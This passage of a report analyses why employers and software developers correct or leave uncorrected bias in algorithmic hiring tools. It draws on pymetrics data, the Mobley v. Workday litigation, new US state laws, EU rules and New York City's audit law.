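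Employers also influence the product. Pymetrics, the developer that Bommasani and Bana studied, scores applicants on how they play online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks. To build a model for an employer, it compares the game results of at least 50 current employees, who serve as examples of success, with those of random people in its database. The employer influences the model mainly by choosing those employees. The model favours applicants who resemble them, so it may miss able applicants of a kind the employer has rarely hired.

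Some developers try to use fairness as a selling point. Brookings' *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring* reports a survey of public statements by 18 developers of hiring assessments. Many of them adjusted their models to keep selection rates similar across groups, even though there was no known court challenge to such a system at the time. So demand from employers, or the prospect of a lawsuit, can have some effect. But the developers rarely disclosed how they built their models or reduced bias in them.

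A developer may struggle to charge for a real improvement if its clients cannot check it. Suppose a correction costs $500,000 to develop and is worth $10,000 to each of the developer's 100 clients. The total benefit would be $1 million, but no single client would pay the full cost. The developer would make the correction if it could charge each client an extra $6,000. But a client that cannot check the improvement has little reason to pay this, especially if a rival claims the same benefit without having done the work.

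### What each side knows

A hiring system may also combine parts from several companies. One program extracts information from CVs, another ranks the applicants, and the employer decides how many to consider. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) reviews research and regulations to work out what each party controls and knows.

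| Party | What it controls | What it often lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Design of the model and its updates | Applicants' race or sex, and how the tool performs at each employer |
| Employer | Choice of product, settings and cut-off | Training data and the workings of the model |
| Job platform | Data on the people who apply through it | A duty to share the data with employers |
| Applicant | Whether to apply or complain | The factors, scores and cut-off used |

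Testing each part of a screening system separately can miss a disparity in the whole. For example, the CV reader, the ranking program and the employer's cut-off might each let through applicants from group B at 90% of the rate for group A. Each part passes the four-fifths test, but together they let through B at 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% of A's rate, which is below the test's 80% threshold.

Even after a disparity is found, it may be unclear who should fix it, because only the developer can change the model and only the employer can change its own settings. A developer may also update its model without checking the effect on each group, and contracts rarely require an updated model to be as fair as the old one. If the disparity grows, the employer may be unable to tell whether the software or the mix of applicants has changed. Sharma and Molamohammadi add that developers may not keep old versions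 and employers may not record their settings, in which case nobody can reconstruct what happened.

Their further claim that no single party could audit the whole system, even if everyone cooperated, seems too pessimistic for simpler arrangements. One company, pymetrics, held the game results, models and scores for 156 employers, along with the race of about 40% of applicants. Its own researchers had pooled the results and found no disparity large enough to prompt scrutiny under American standards. In the pooled data, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, an adverse impact ratio of 0.90.

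Bommasani and Bana used the company's data to examine each position separately and found that 10.6% of the positions they could test had an adverse impact on Black applicants. If pymetrics had recommended Black applicants to those positions as often as the most-selected group, another 11,513 applications would have gone forward. The developer already had the data to find this disparity, but pooling the positions had hidden it. The researchers had no information on how well applicants would have done the jobs, so they could not tell whether a fairer model would also have been a better one.

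### When rivals buy the same system

In Becker's argument, people whom a biased firm rejects find work with a rival that judges them better. But a rival that has bought the same system may reject them too. Researchers call the use of the same or similar algorithms by many decision-makers algorithmic monoculture. In 2021, the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan described the common worry that if a shared system rates an applicant poorly for some reason, that person may be locked out of the whole market.

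Monoculture also changes who profits from correcting a bias. Suppose each developer independently has a one-in-five chance of producing a system that badly underrates group B. If ten rival employers use ten different developers, at least one employer will almost certainly have a system that rates B correctly, and it can profit from the others' mistake. If all ten use the same developer, there is a one-in-five chance that they all underrate B. They would then all lose money by rejecting good applicants, but none would fall behind the others. Real developers' mistakes are not independent, since developers may use similar data or build on the same underlying model, so buying from different companies gives less protection than this example suggests.

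Bommasani and Bana provide the first large-scale evidence from real applicants. Most of pymetrics' games were the same for every employer, and the company reused a person's results for 330 days, so one poor performance could affect many applications. More than one employer used the same model in 42 cases, and an applicant who failed at one of these employers was certain to fail at any other using that model. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendations. If the four results had been independent and each had the average rejection rate of 41.8%, the figure would have been about 3%.

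The researchers compared this with an experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms, which probably had few developers in common. In that experiment, the share of applicants whom every firm rejected was close to what chance would produce. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the experimenters designed their invented applicants to be equally attractive to employers. Real applicants differ in ability, and even unconnected employers tend to reject the same weak candidates. Without a measure of ability, Bommasani and Bana could not say how many of the people rejected everywhere deserved a chance.

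Their simulation also suggests that models from one developer can disagree. They asked pymetrics to score 939 real applicants with 495 of its models, and at least 52 models recommended each applicant. But people do not apply everywhere, and when the researchers limited each person to positions linked to their real applications by shared applicants, a person needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%. Ten would have been enough if the decisions had been independent.

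Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that monoculture leaves more people without work. If the number of jobs is fixed, a shared system changes who goes without a job but not how many people do. Employers that share a ranking do not all hire the same person, because the first takes the top candidate and the second takes the runner-up. Hedden and Raghavan also argue that bias may be easier to find and remove when one system makes all the decisions.

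Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that separate systems can pool more information than one and try out a wider range of people, while a shared system tends to favour familiar types. A single system that combined many different models could do as well or better, but they are unsure whether anyone could build one in practice.

This loss of information makes bias harder to correct even if the number of jobs stays the same. When employers use different systems, some people rejected by one employer get jobs at another, and their work there can reveal the first employer's mistake. If every employer rejects the same kind of applicant, no firm has a record of how such people perform, and the problem of selective labels affects the whole market. However, a developer that discovers the mistake can correct it for all its clients at once.

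### What buyers could change

Large buyers have enough influence to ask for better evidence. As of May 2023, more than 60% of the hundred largest American companies and eight of the ten largest federal agencies used HireVue's algorithms, according to a report that Bommasani and Bana cite. If those agencies adopted a common purchasing standard, HireVue would have a strong reason to meet it, and private employers could benefit from the same tests.

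A useful standard would require selection rates for each position, a record of every version of the model, and the right to test the model on past applicants. Since pymetrics could score the same people with hundreds of models, a buyer should be able to ask for at least two and compare the results. If the buyer had also hired some people with low scores, it could see whether either model had underrated them. But expensive tests could drive out small developers, leaving more employers dependent on the same few systems.

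Tests would help most when better screening is also more profitable. A buyer that learns that one product overlooks good applicants has a reason to choose the other. But if the product with the larger disparity turns out to be slightly more accurate, the buyer may choose it for that reason, unless the purchasing standard limits disparities as well as errors.

Employers could also learn from one another's decisions. More than half a million people in the pymetrics data applied to several positions. If one employer rejected a person whom another hired, and the second shared a record of that person's work, the developer could begin to fill in the missing outcomes for rejected applicants. The developer would need to interpret these records carefully, because the second employer may have seen a strength the first missed, and the jobs may differ. Sharing records also raises privacy problems. Bommasani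 and Bana warn that competitors who pool data through one developer may compete less for workers, which would hurt applicants.

A contract can make the party able to fix a fault bear its cost. Suppose an error in a developer's model costs an employer $300,000 in poor hires. The developer could fix the error for $50,000, but the employer cannot fix it. If the employer bears the loss, the developer has little reason to act unless it expects to lose the client. If the contract makes the developer repay the loss, the developer saves $250,000 by fixing the model. The same term would work badly if the employer's own cut-off had caused the loss, because the employer could change the cut-off for almost nothing but would have no reason to if the developer had to pay.

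Sharma and Molamohammadi therefore recommend making developers responsible for their training data and models, and employers responsible for settings and monitoring. The two would agree on how to divide liability for faults that arise from the combination. Contracts should also set deadlines for repairs and specify who pays for them. They suggest that employers decide in advance what level of disparity will lead them to suspend the system, how people will screen applicants in the meantime, and how to reconsider applicants the system has already rejected. To apply these terms, the parties would need a log of model versions, cut-offs and manual changes. The review offers no evidence on how well these proposals work.

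Even with a repayment term, an employer may have no loss to recover if a system wrongly rejects many capable applicants but every job still gets filled. A public agency could close this gap by requiring the developer to make a fixed payment whenever agreed tests show that its model wrongly rejects one group more often than another, even if the agency has lost no money.

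## How legal liability changes the decision

Competition gives an operator no reason to correct a system when the correction would make its decisions less profitable, but the law may. In the correction condition, V + pL + R > C, liability is the term pL, the probability of losing a lawsuit multiplied by the cost of losing it. Suppose that a fairer hiring model would cost an employer $2 million in worse decisions (V = −$2 million) and $0.5 million to build and test (C = $0.5 million), and that nobody outside the firm would notice the change (R = 0). If losing a lawsuit would cost the employer $25 million, it corrects the model only when p is above 2.5 / 25, or 10%.

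Only the risk that the correction removes counts towards p. If the employer has a 15% chance of losing a lawsuit with the old model and an 8% chance with the new one, p is 7% and it keeps the old model. The size of the loss matters just as much. For the employer to switch, p would have to exceed 50% if the possible loss were $5 million, but only 2.5% if it were $100 million.

### Why the risk of paying is often small

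An operator pays only if somebody sues, the court lets the case go ahead for a large group of applicants, and the group wins. Suppose the chance of a lawsuit is 30%, and the chances of the next two steps, if the case gets that far, are 50% and 40%. The chance of all three, p, is then 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 6%, so the employer in the example keeps its model. If a new law required employers to tell applicants when software had screened them, and this doubled the chance of a lawsuit to 60%, p would rise to 12% and the employer would correct the model.

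Many applicants do not know that software screened them. Experts think this is one reason there have been few lawsuits so far, along with the difficulty of suing over new technology, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Even an applicant who suspects the software cannot see a disparity from a single rejection, because it shows up only in the results of many people.

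Proving bias is also expensive compared with what one applicant has lost. If a biased system lowers an applicant's chance of a job by 2 percentage points, and the job would have paid $40,000 more than the applicant's next best option, the expected loss is $800. That would not cover a statistician's fee for analysing the employer's records, so these cases are practical only when many applicants sue together.

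Delay reduces the threat further. An operator that discounts future costs at 10% a year treats a $25 million payment due in four years as a cost of about $17 million today. In the example, p would then have to exceed 14.6%. Legal fees strengthen the threat, because the operator pays them long before any judgment.

Under Title VII, the main US federal law against employment discrimination, people who win a disparate impact case can recover lost pay, but not the compensatory and punitive damages available for intentional discrimination. Keeping a screening system despite knowing about a disparity does not by itself count as intentional discrimination, because courts require evidence that the employer wanted the disparity. An employer that knows its system is biased can therefore face the same limited penalty as one that overlooked the bias.

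Finally, the business-necessity defence protects accurate models. The law forbids an employer to use membership of a protected group directly, even when a generalisation about the group is true. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that the Los Angeles water and power department could not charge women more than men for the same pension, although women live longer on average. But a system that infers much of the same information from addresses or career histories comes under disparate impact law, which lets the employer defend a practice that predicts job performance.

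The claimant can still win by finding a less discriminatory alternative, but Upstart and its monitor could not agree on how much accuracy such an alternative may lose. If courts accept only alternatives that are at least as accurate, the law will mostly affect mispredictions and bad proxies, which operators already have some profit motive to correct, and will add little pressure where V is negative.

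### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American case on liability for screening software shows many of these obstacles. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software and was rejected every time. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. He sued Workday in February 2023, alleging that its software discriminates by race, age and disability. Workday denies this, saying its tools assess only qualifications and that its customers make the decisions.

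Workday argued that, as a software vendor, it was not covered by laws written for employers. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected that argument in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (July 2024). Federal discrimination laws define an employer to include its agents. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers delegated part of their hiring to its software, including the power to reject applicants, so Workday could be liable as their agent.

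Lin limited this ruling to software that takes part in the decision. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent. The ruling does cover tools that recommend some candidates and reject others, whether or not a person operates them.

At the hearing, Lin described a developer whose tool rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college. The developer knows this, but the employers using the tool do not. Workday's lawyer accepted that nobody could sue an employer for intentional discrimination unless the employer knew what was happening. Lin concluded that if the developer was not liable either, it appeared that nobody would be.

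Lin let the disparate impact claims go ahead but dismissed Mobley's other claims. Lin ruled that Workday was not an employment agency because it did not find workers for employers. Mobley had also not alleged facts showing that Workday intended to discriminate. He had argued that it was aware of its tools' effects, but the law does not treat awareness as intent. Lin dismissed his claim that Workday helped its customers break California's discrimination law because he had not alleged that any particular employer discriminated against him, but allowed him to rewrite it.

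In May 2025 Lin let Mobley invite other applicants to join the age claim. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) defines the group as people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Applicants meet that last condition if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened their application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and either the employer received the result or the system rejected them automatically.

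Workday objected that applicants had different qualifications and that employers used its features differently. Lin replied that everyone in the group raised the same central issue of whether the AI put older applicants at a disadvantage. But the ruling was preliminary, with a low standard of proof, and its only direct effect was to let the claimants notify others. She postponed deciding whether the system works the same way for everyone and what score counts as a recommendation.

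A nationwide claim of this kind also depends on an overall disparity, which can hide large differences between employers, as it did in the pymetrics data. A claim based on pymetrics' overall ratio would be hard to win, and claims about single positions might be too small to justify the legal costs.

### Three rulings in 2026

On 6 March 2026 Lin held that job applicants, not only existing employees, can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere in the country have held the opposite (HR Dive, 2026), so the same system could carry a different legal risk in Chicago than in San Francisco. Employment lawyer Heather Bussing thinks Workday may be trying to contest everything and delay the case while it works out how to settle. Delay puts pressure on claimants with little money, but she notes in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley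 v. Workday* that several law firms are backing this case because they want to set a precedent.

On 29 May a magistrate judge ruled that Workday could withhold its bias-testing data from the claimants because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). The judge also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' data on applicants, because Workday had no right to obtain that data on demand. Some customers had told the claimants to ask Workday for it. The claimants did win access to reports on Workday's own workforce, which could show what Workday knew about disparities, since it uses the same tools in its own hiring.

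On 22 June Lin allowed claims under California's discrimination law, including claims from people who neither live in the state nor applied for jobs there. The claimants had alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that she also held that an agent is directly liable for its own conduct under this law, whether or not its customers are liable. If other courts agree, a developer based in California could face claims under that state's law wherever its customers are.

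Lin also let one claimant, a cancer survivor with asthma, argue that the software can detect illness from signs such as medical leave. She dismissed a claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because the claimants had not asked permission to add it.

### The fight over the size of the case

In September 2026 the claimants asked Lin to certify the case as a class action. The existing age claim covers only people who opt in, but a class action can cover everyone affected who doesn't opt out. On 10 November Workday opposed that request and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

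In filings described in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence that its AI assessed the great majority of those 15,000 people. Two companies built the three disputed features, and each customer decides whether to turn them on. Workday also says that the claimants' expert did not analyse age, because the claimants had obtained no age data, and declined to give an opinion on causation.

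These gaps are serious if Workday describes them correctly, but they exist partly because of who holds the data. Showing that a system disadvantages older applicants requires knowing applicants' ages, or something that reveals them, such as a graduation year. Workday's customers held this information, and the claimants could not get it from them by asking Workday.

Workday also makes a weaker argument, that claimants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. But most applications end that way. Dayton's BIN 1340 reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) that, according to the claimants' filing, employers using Workday received more than 356 million applications in 2024 and made more than 27 million job offers, or about one offer for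 every 13 applications. To find out whether the features made a difference, an analyst would have to compare rejection rates for similar applicants of different ages, with the features on and off.

The size of the group could matter more to Workday's decision than its chance of losing. Suppose a correction would cost $2.5 million and each claimant could recover $1,000. With 15,000 claimants, the possible loss is $15 million, so the correction saves money on average if the chance of losing exceeds about 17%. With a class of one million people, the possible loss is $1 billion, and the chance of losing only has to exceed 0.25%. If Judge Lin breaks up the group and refuses to certify a class, each claimant would have to sue alone, and few would find it worthwhile.

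No court has decided whether Workday's software discriminates. The rulings so far settle only what the claimants may try to prove, whom they may sue and what evidence they may see.

### Developer, employer or both

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that liability should generally fall on whoever can avoid a harm most cheaply. For a screening system, who that is depends on what is wrong with the system.

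Suppose a developer sells one model to 100 employers. A fault in the training data creates an expected legal loss of $100,000 at each employer, or $10 million in total. The developer could repair the model for $1 million, while each employer would have to spend $200,000 on its own study to find the fault and work around it. One employer has also chosen a bad cut-off, which creates another expected loss of $100,000. That employer could change the cut-off for $1,000, but the developer would have to spend $500,000 monitoring its customers to find the problem.

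| Who is liable | Fault in the training data | Bad cut-off at one employer |
|---|---|---|
| Employers only | Nobody corrects it | The employer corrects it |
| Developer only | The developer corrects it | Nobody corrects it |
| Each for its own fault | The developer corrects it | The employer corrects it |

In the top row, the employers could in theory jointly pay the developer to repair the model. Ronald Coase showed in 1960 that if bargaining costs nothing, the parties will reach the efficient outcome regardless of who is liable. But 100 employers that cannot see the fault are unlikely to organise a payment to remove it.

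Lin used similar reasoning in 2024. An appeals court had held in 1993 that employees could not sue individual supervisors, partly because an employer that must pay for a supervisor's discrimination will quickly stop it. Lin found that this rationale did not apply to Workday, because no one had alleged that its customers tightly controlled the company or its tools.

Dividing liability also creates problems. Courts need records to determine who was at fault for a disparity, and each side will blame the other. Suppose a developer could have prevented all of a $25 million loss, but a court mistakenly assigns it only 70%, or $17.5 million. A $2.5 million correction then saves the developer money on average only if the probability of incurring the loss is above 14.3%, compared with 10% if the developer bore the full loss.

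Developer liability alone also works poorly when the developer is small. A start-up with assets of $5 million cannot lose more than that, however many applicants its software harms. In the same example, the start-up would correct the model only if p were above 50%. Large employers have more to lose, so making them liable too gives them a reason to check the software they buy and to avoid developers that could not pay damages.

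Contracts can undo the incentives that liability creates. A powerful developer may require its customers to cover any damages it has to pay, which leaves it little reason to correct the model even if a court finds it at fault. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, passed in 2026, voids such clauses when they protect a developer or deployer from the consequences of its own discriminatory acts or omissions. Developers and deployers can still buy insurance, which could also weaken the incentive unless insurers charge more for riskier systems.

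### Federal retreat and new state laws

The federal government has become less willing to bring disparate impact cases. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces employment discrimination law, opposed Workday's attempt to have Mobley's case dismissed. It later deleted the AI guidance it had cited, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs federal agencies to stop, as far as the law allows, using disparate impact.

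The order cannot repeal the disparate impact provision that Congress added to Title VII in 1991, so applicants can still sue, as Mobley's case shows. But the commission can demand an employer's records without first finding thousands of claimants, so its withdrawal removes the party best able to prove disparate impact.

The retreat has gone further in credit. In July 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, said it would stop examining them for disparate impact. That November the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to remove the doctrine from its equal credit rules. The equal credit law does not mention disparate impact as explicitly as Title VII does, so lenders have more reason than employers to expect p to fall. If p falls, a lender in Upstart's position would have less to gain from giving up even a little accuracy.

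Since January 2026, an Illinois law known as HB 3773 has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring, even if they did not intend it. The law also forbids them to use zip codes as a stand-in for a protected group and requires them to tell people that they use AI. Rules from California's civil rights regulator, in force since October 2025, confirm that existing discrimination law covers automated hiring systems and that a company making decisions on an employer's behalf can count as its agent. The California rules also require employers to keep the relevant records for four years.

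Connecticut's SB 5, in force since 1 October 2026, prevents employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) calls this the strictest employer-liability provision in any state. The provision may change less than that description suggests, because federal law already makes employers responsible for hiring they delegate. Illinois's ban on discriminatory effects could matter more.

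### What Colorado's new law does

Colorado first passed a law that required organisations using AI to take steps to prevent discrimination. It was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but a federal court blocked its enforcement in April (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). In May the governor signed Senate Bill 26-189 to replace that law. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

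Most of the new duties concern notice and transparency, which the two law summaries emphasise. A deployer must tell people that it uses software to help make important decisions about jobs, credit, housing and other services. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the software's role, and the person can ask for a human review where this is "commercially reasonable". A developer must tell its customers about the system's known limitations and risks. Neither the deployer nor the developer has to measure or reduce disparities.

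But the Colorado General Assembly also included a section on liability, which requires courts to divide fault between developer and deployer when someone sues under the state's existing discrimination laws. A developer is liable only if the system materially influenced the decision and the deployer used it as the developer intended or agreed. Neither using software nor complying with the new law's notice rules is a defence. Together with the ban on protective contract clauses, these provisions come close to the arrangement in the bottom row of the table above.

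The act gives applicants no new right to sue, so someone who never received the required notice has to rely on the state's attorney general. The attorney general must first give the company 60 days to fix most violations, but not knowing or repeated ones. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming that enforcement would take less than half of one employee's time. The threat of state enforcement will therefore probably be small. The notices may matter more, because applicants learn from them that there is something to ask about.

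The law also leaves out some of the systems exposed in earlier cases. Hospitals are exempt from most of its duties when they make decisions about patients, so it would have done little about the model that predicted patients' costs. It excludes some fraud controls, and that exclusion could cover software like the British benefits department's model.

### European rules

The European Union relies more on regulators than on lawsuits. Its AI Act classes software for selecting job applicants as high-risk. A developer will have to examine its training data for bias, and an employer will have to monitor the system and arrange human oversight. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

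Until then, European applicants have to rely mainly on older discrimination and data protection laws. Once a claimant shows facts that suggest discrimination, the employer usually has to prove that it did not discriminate, which helps applicants who cannot inspect the software. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI. The EU's new rules on defective products cover software, but discrimination alone does not entitle a person to compensation under them.

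### What happened when regulation ended

The best evidence that legal pressure can change how employers choose people comes from US federal contractors. A 1965 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required larger contractors to write affirmative-action plans with goals for employing minorities and women. A contractor that failed to comply could lose its government business.

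In *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (2017), Conrad Miller compared workplaces that came under this regulation, or left it, at different times between 1978 and 2004. Five years after a workplace first came under the rules, the Black share of its employees had risen by an average of 0.8 percentage points, or eight more Black employees in a workplace of 1,000. The share kept rising at a similar pace even after the workplace stopped being a contractor.

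If fairer hiring had cost these employers money every year, they should have reversed it when the pressure ended. Miller argues that regulation led them to invest in better applicant screening, which remained useful afterwards. In the earlier example, an employer with few applicants from group B would not pay $100,000 for a better test that gained it only about $17,000. If legal pressure adds $90,000 to the benefit, the employer develops the test. When the pressure ends, it keeps using the test because the $100,000 is already spent and the test still helps it find good workers.

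A survey of employers that Harry Holzer and David Neumark published in 2000 fits this explanation. Employers that practised affirmative action used more methods to recruit and screen applicants, and were more likely to evaluate their employees formally. But the survey compared different employers at one time, so it cannot show that affirmative action caused them to screen more carefully.

Miller's result has other possible explanations. Black employees may have referred friends for later vacancies, and some employers may have hoped to win another contract. The regulation also differed from a lawsuit, since contractors had goals to meet and a valuable customer to lose. Still, the result is hard to explain if employers were already using the best available methods and their low Black employment reflected only accurate predictions. It suggests that a temporary rise in pL can have a lasting effect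 when the obstacle is the initial cost of better screening. An operator whose V stays negative after it has paid that cost would have an incentive to return to its old system.

### Overreaction, quotas and human judgement

Critics argue that heavy liability can hurt the people it is meant to protect. Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Angrist found in 2001 that employment of disabled men fell after the Americans with Disabilities Act took effect in the 1990s. One explanation is that employers avoided hiring people who might later sue over accommodation or dismissal. Other economists dispute whether the act caused the fall, but liability can discourage hiring when employing someone creates more legal exposure than rejecting them.

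Liability for biased screening is less likely to have this effect, because the rejection itself gives the applicant grounds to sue. Employers could still overreact in other ways. A class action covering a million people may also lead a developer to withdraw a useful product or settle a weak case, because the possible loss is so large. Courts can limit this by requiring good statistical evidence before they certify a large class, as long as claimants can get the data they need.

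A related objection is that firms will treat the four-fifths rule as a quota. An employer can raise its adverse impact ratio without hiring more people. Suppose it accepts 25% of applicants from group A and 15 of 100 from group B, a ratio of 0.6. If it discourages 40 of B's weaker candidates from applying, it still hires 15 people from B, but now from 60 applicants, so the ratio rises to 1. In Coate and Loury's model, requiring employers to promote groups at equal rates can also reduce workers' incentive to train.

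American law lets an employer defend unequal selection rates if its business needs explain them. Since 1991 it has also barred employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs by race. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because too few Black candidates had scored well enough. An employer that corrects a disparity may therefore create a new legal risk, which it should weigh against the one it avoids. Finding a better test, or choosing the fairer of two equally accurate models before anyone applies, is probably safer than changing people's results afterwards.

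The most troubling objection to liability is that employers may go back to human judgement, which is harder to test. Claimants can sue together more easily when one system screened them all in the same way. In 2011 the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue Walmart together, largely because local managers had decided pay and promotion at their own discretion. The Court said a case against a company that used one biased test for everybody would be different, and the District Court for the Northern District of California relied on that distinction when it let Mobley notify other applicants. An employer could therefore face less legal risk from 500 biased recruiters than from one equally biased system.

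This gives employers a reason to drop software even when it selects candidates better and more fairly than their recruiters. It also gives them a reason to keep a person formally in charge, since Workday's main defence is that its customers make the decisions. Colorado's legislators tried to prevent token human review by requiring a trained reviewer who looks at the evidence and does not simply follow the software. But this requirement applies only when someone asks for a review after a bad outcome.

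Weaker liability for software would remove the imbalance, but only by making biased software as hard to challenge as biased recruiters. Legislators could instead require employers to keep comparable records of human decisions, including who applied, who rejected them and the reason given. Claimants could then test recruiters for bias much as they test software, and employers would have less to gain by switching back to human screening.

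## Whether audits and disclosure lead to correction

An operator may decide not to test its screening system for bias, because a test may reveal a fault that is expensive to correct and applicants who later sue may obtain the results. Legislators and researchers have tried to change that decision by requiring audits, publishing the names of companies with bad results and giving applicants the right to see their own files. Some legislators have done the opposite and barred employers from asking for certain information.

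### Why an operator may prefer not to test

American rules give employers a reason not to check their hiring systems for bias. According to *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019), an employer has to validate a selection procedure, or show that it is related to the job, only if the procedure has a disparate impact. An employer that finds a disparity may therefore have to pay for a validation study, and it can lose in court if it then ignores an affordable alternative. Cen and colleagues note that employers may also fear that looking for an alternative will expose them to lawsuits for reverse discrimination.

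Suppose an employer thinks there is a 30% chance that its system is seriously biased against one group. A test costs $100,000. Correcting a bias is equally likely to cost $0.5 million or $10 million, including both engineering and the cost of any worse decisions that result. Losing a lawsuit over the bias would cost $25 million. The chance of losing is 6% if nobody has tested the system and 20% if claimants can obtain a report that shows the bias. Correcting the bias removes this risk.

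Without a test, the employer's expected cost is 0.3 × 0.06 × $25 million, or $0.45 million. If it tests and finds a bias, the expected cost of keeping the system rises to 0.2 × $25 million, or $5 million. It would therefore correct a fault that costs $0.5 million to fix, but keep the system if the fix costs more than $5 million. The expected cost of testing is $0.1 million plus 0.3 × ($0.5 million + $5 million) / 2, or $0.925 million. The employer's expected cost is therefore lower if it doesn't test, even though a test might reveal a fault it would correct.

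The next table shows how different rules change this choice.

| Rule | Expected cost without a test | Expected cost with a test | Does the employer test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimants can obtain the results | $0.45m | $0.925m | No |
| The same, but employers that do not test face an expected penalty of $0.6m | $1.05m | $0.925m | Yes |
| Results are privileged, so the chance of losing stays at 6% | $0.45m | $0.40m | Yes |
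| Testing counts in the employer's favour and cuts the chance of losing to 3% | $0.45m | $0.29m | Yes |
| Courts treat an untested employer as if it had known, so the chance of losing is 20% either way | $1.50m | $0.925m | Yes |

Whenever the employer tests, it corrects the fault that is cheap to fix and leaves the expensive one. The $10 million correction would be worthwhile only if the chance of losing exceeded 40%.

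Legal privilege keeps claimants from seeing certain material prepared for legal advice, as it did with Workday's testing data. After New York officials criticised audits of hiring software, the law firm DLA Piper suggested in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) that employers ask outside lawyers for a "privileged review" of theirs. Such reviews may lead employers to correct faults that are cheap to fix and that they would otherwise never find. But applicants harmed by a fault that is expensive to fix lose the best evidence of it.

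Courts can also give too much credit for testing, which California's rules allow them to consider. If that credit cut the employer's chance of losing to 1%, keeping even the fault that is cheap to fix would have an expected cost of only $0.25 million. The employer would then run the test but correct nothing. A court can avoid this by giving credit for the corrections an employer makes after a test, and little or no credit for the test alone.

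The same problem arises in product safety. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1985 that a seller may choose not to test its product if the law would force it to disclose the result. In a 2012 model, Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell found that firms may learn more about the risks of their products when disclosure is voluntary, because they can keep bad news to themselves. But if firms must pay for the harm they cause whether or not they were careless, the disclosure rule makes no difference. The last row of the table comes closest to this, because the employer can no longer reduce its liability by staying ignorant.

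The example leaves out any gain from better decisions. If a correction also helped the employer find better workers, the employer would have another reason to test. Operators have the most reason to avoid a test when they suspect that V is negative.

### New York City's compulsory audits

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, an employer that uses such software must have it tested every year by an independent auditor, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The auditor reports selection rates and adverse impact ratios by sex, race and the two combined. The law does not cover age or disability.

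It also sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and comply, while one that publishes nothing risks a penalty of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. One violation a day at the top rate costs $547,500 a year. In the earlier example, testing raised the employer's expected cost by $475,000, so this penalty would persuade it to test only if the chance of paying for a full year were above 87%. (The law does not specify whether a violation means one system, one job posting or one applicant, so the true maximum could be much higher.)

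Employers also have much discretion over whether the law applies to them. The law covers software only if the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can use identical software and have different duties because one describes it as a minor factor.

In autumn 2023, 155 students searched for the required documents on the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. They were looking as a determined job applicant might, but did not submit applications, so they would have missed notices sent only to applicants. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports the results:

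| | Employers | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without openings there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both. But the researchers could not say how many of the others were breaking the law, because an employer with no audit on its website might not use any covered software. They called this uncertainty "null compliance". They wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One employer said it used such software elsewhere but had stopped using it for jobs in New York.

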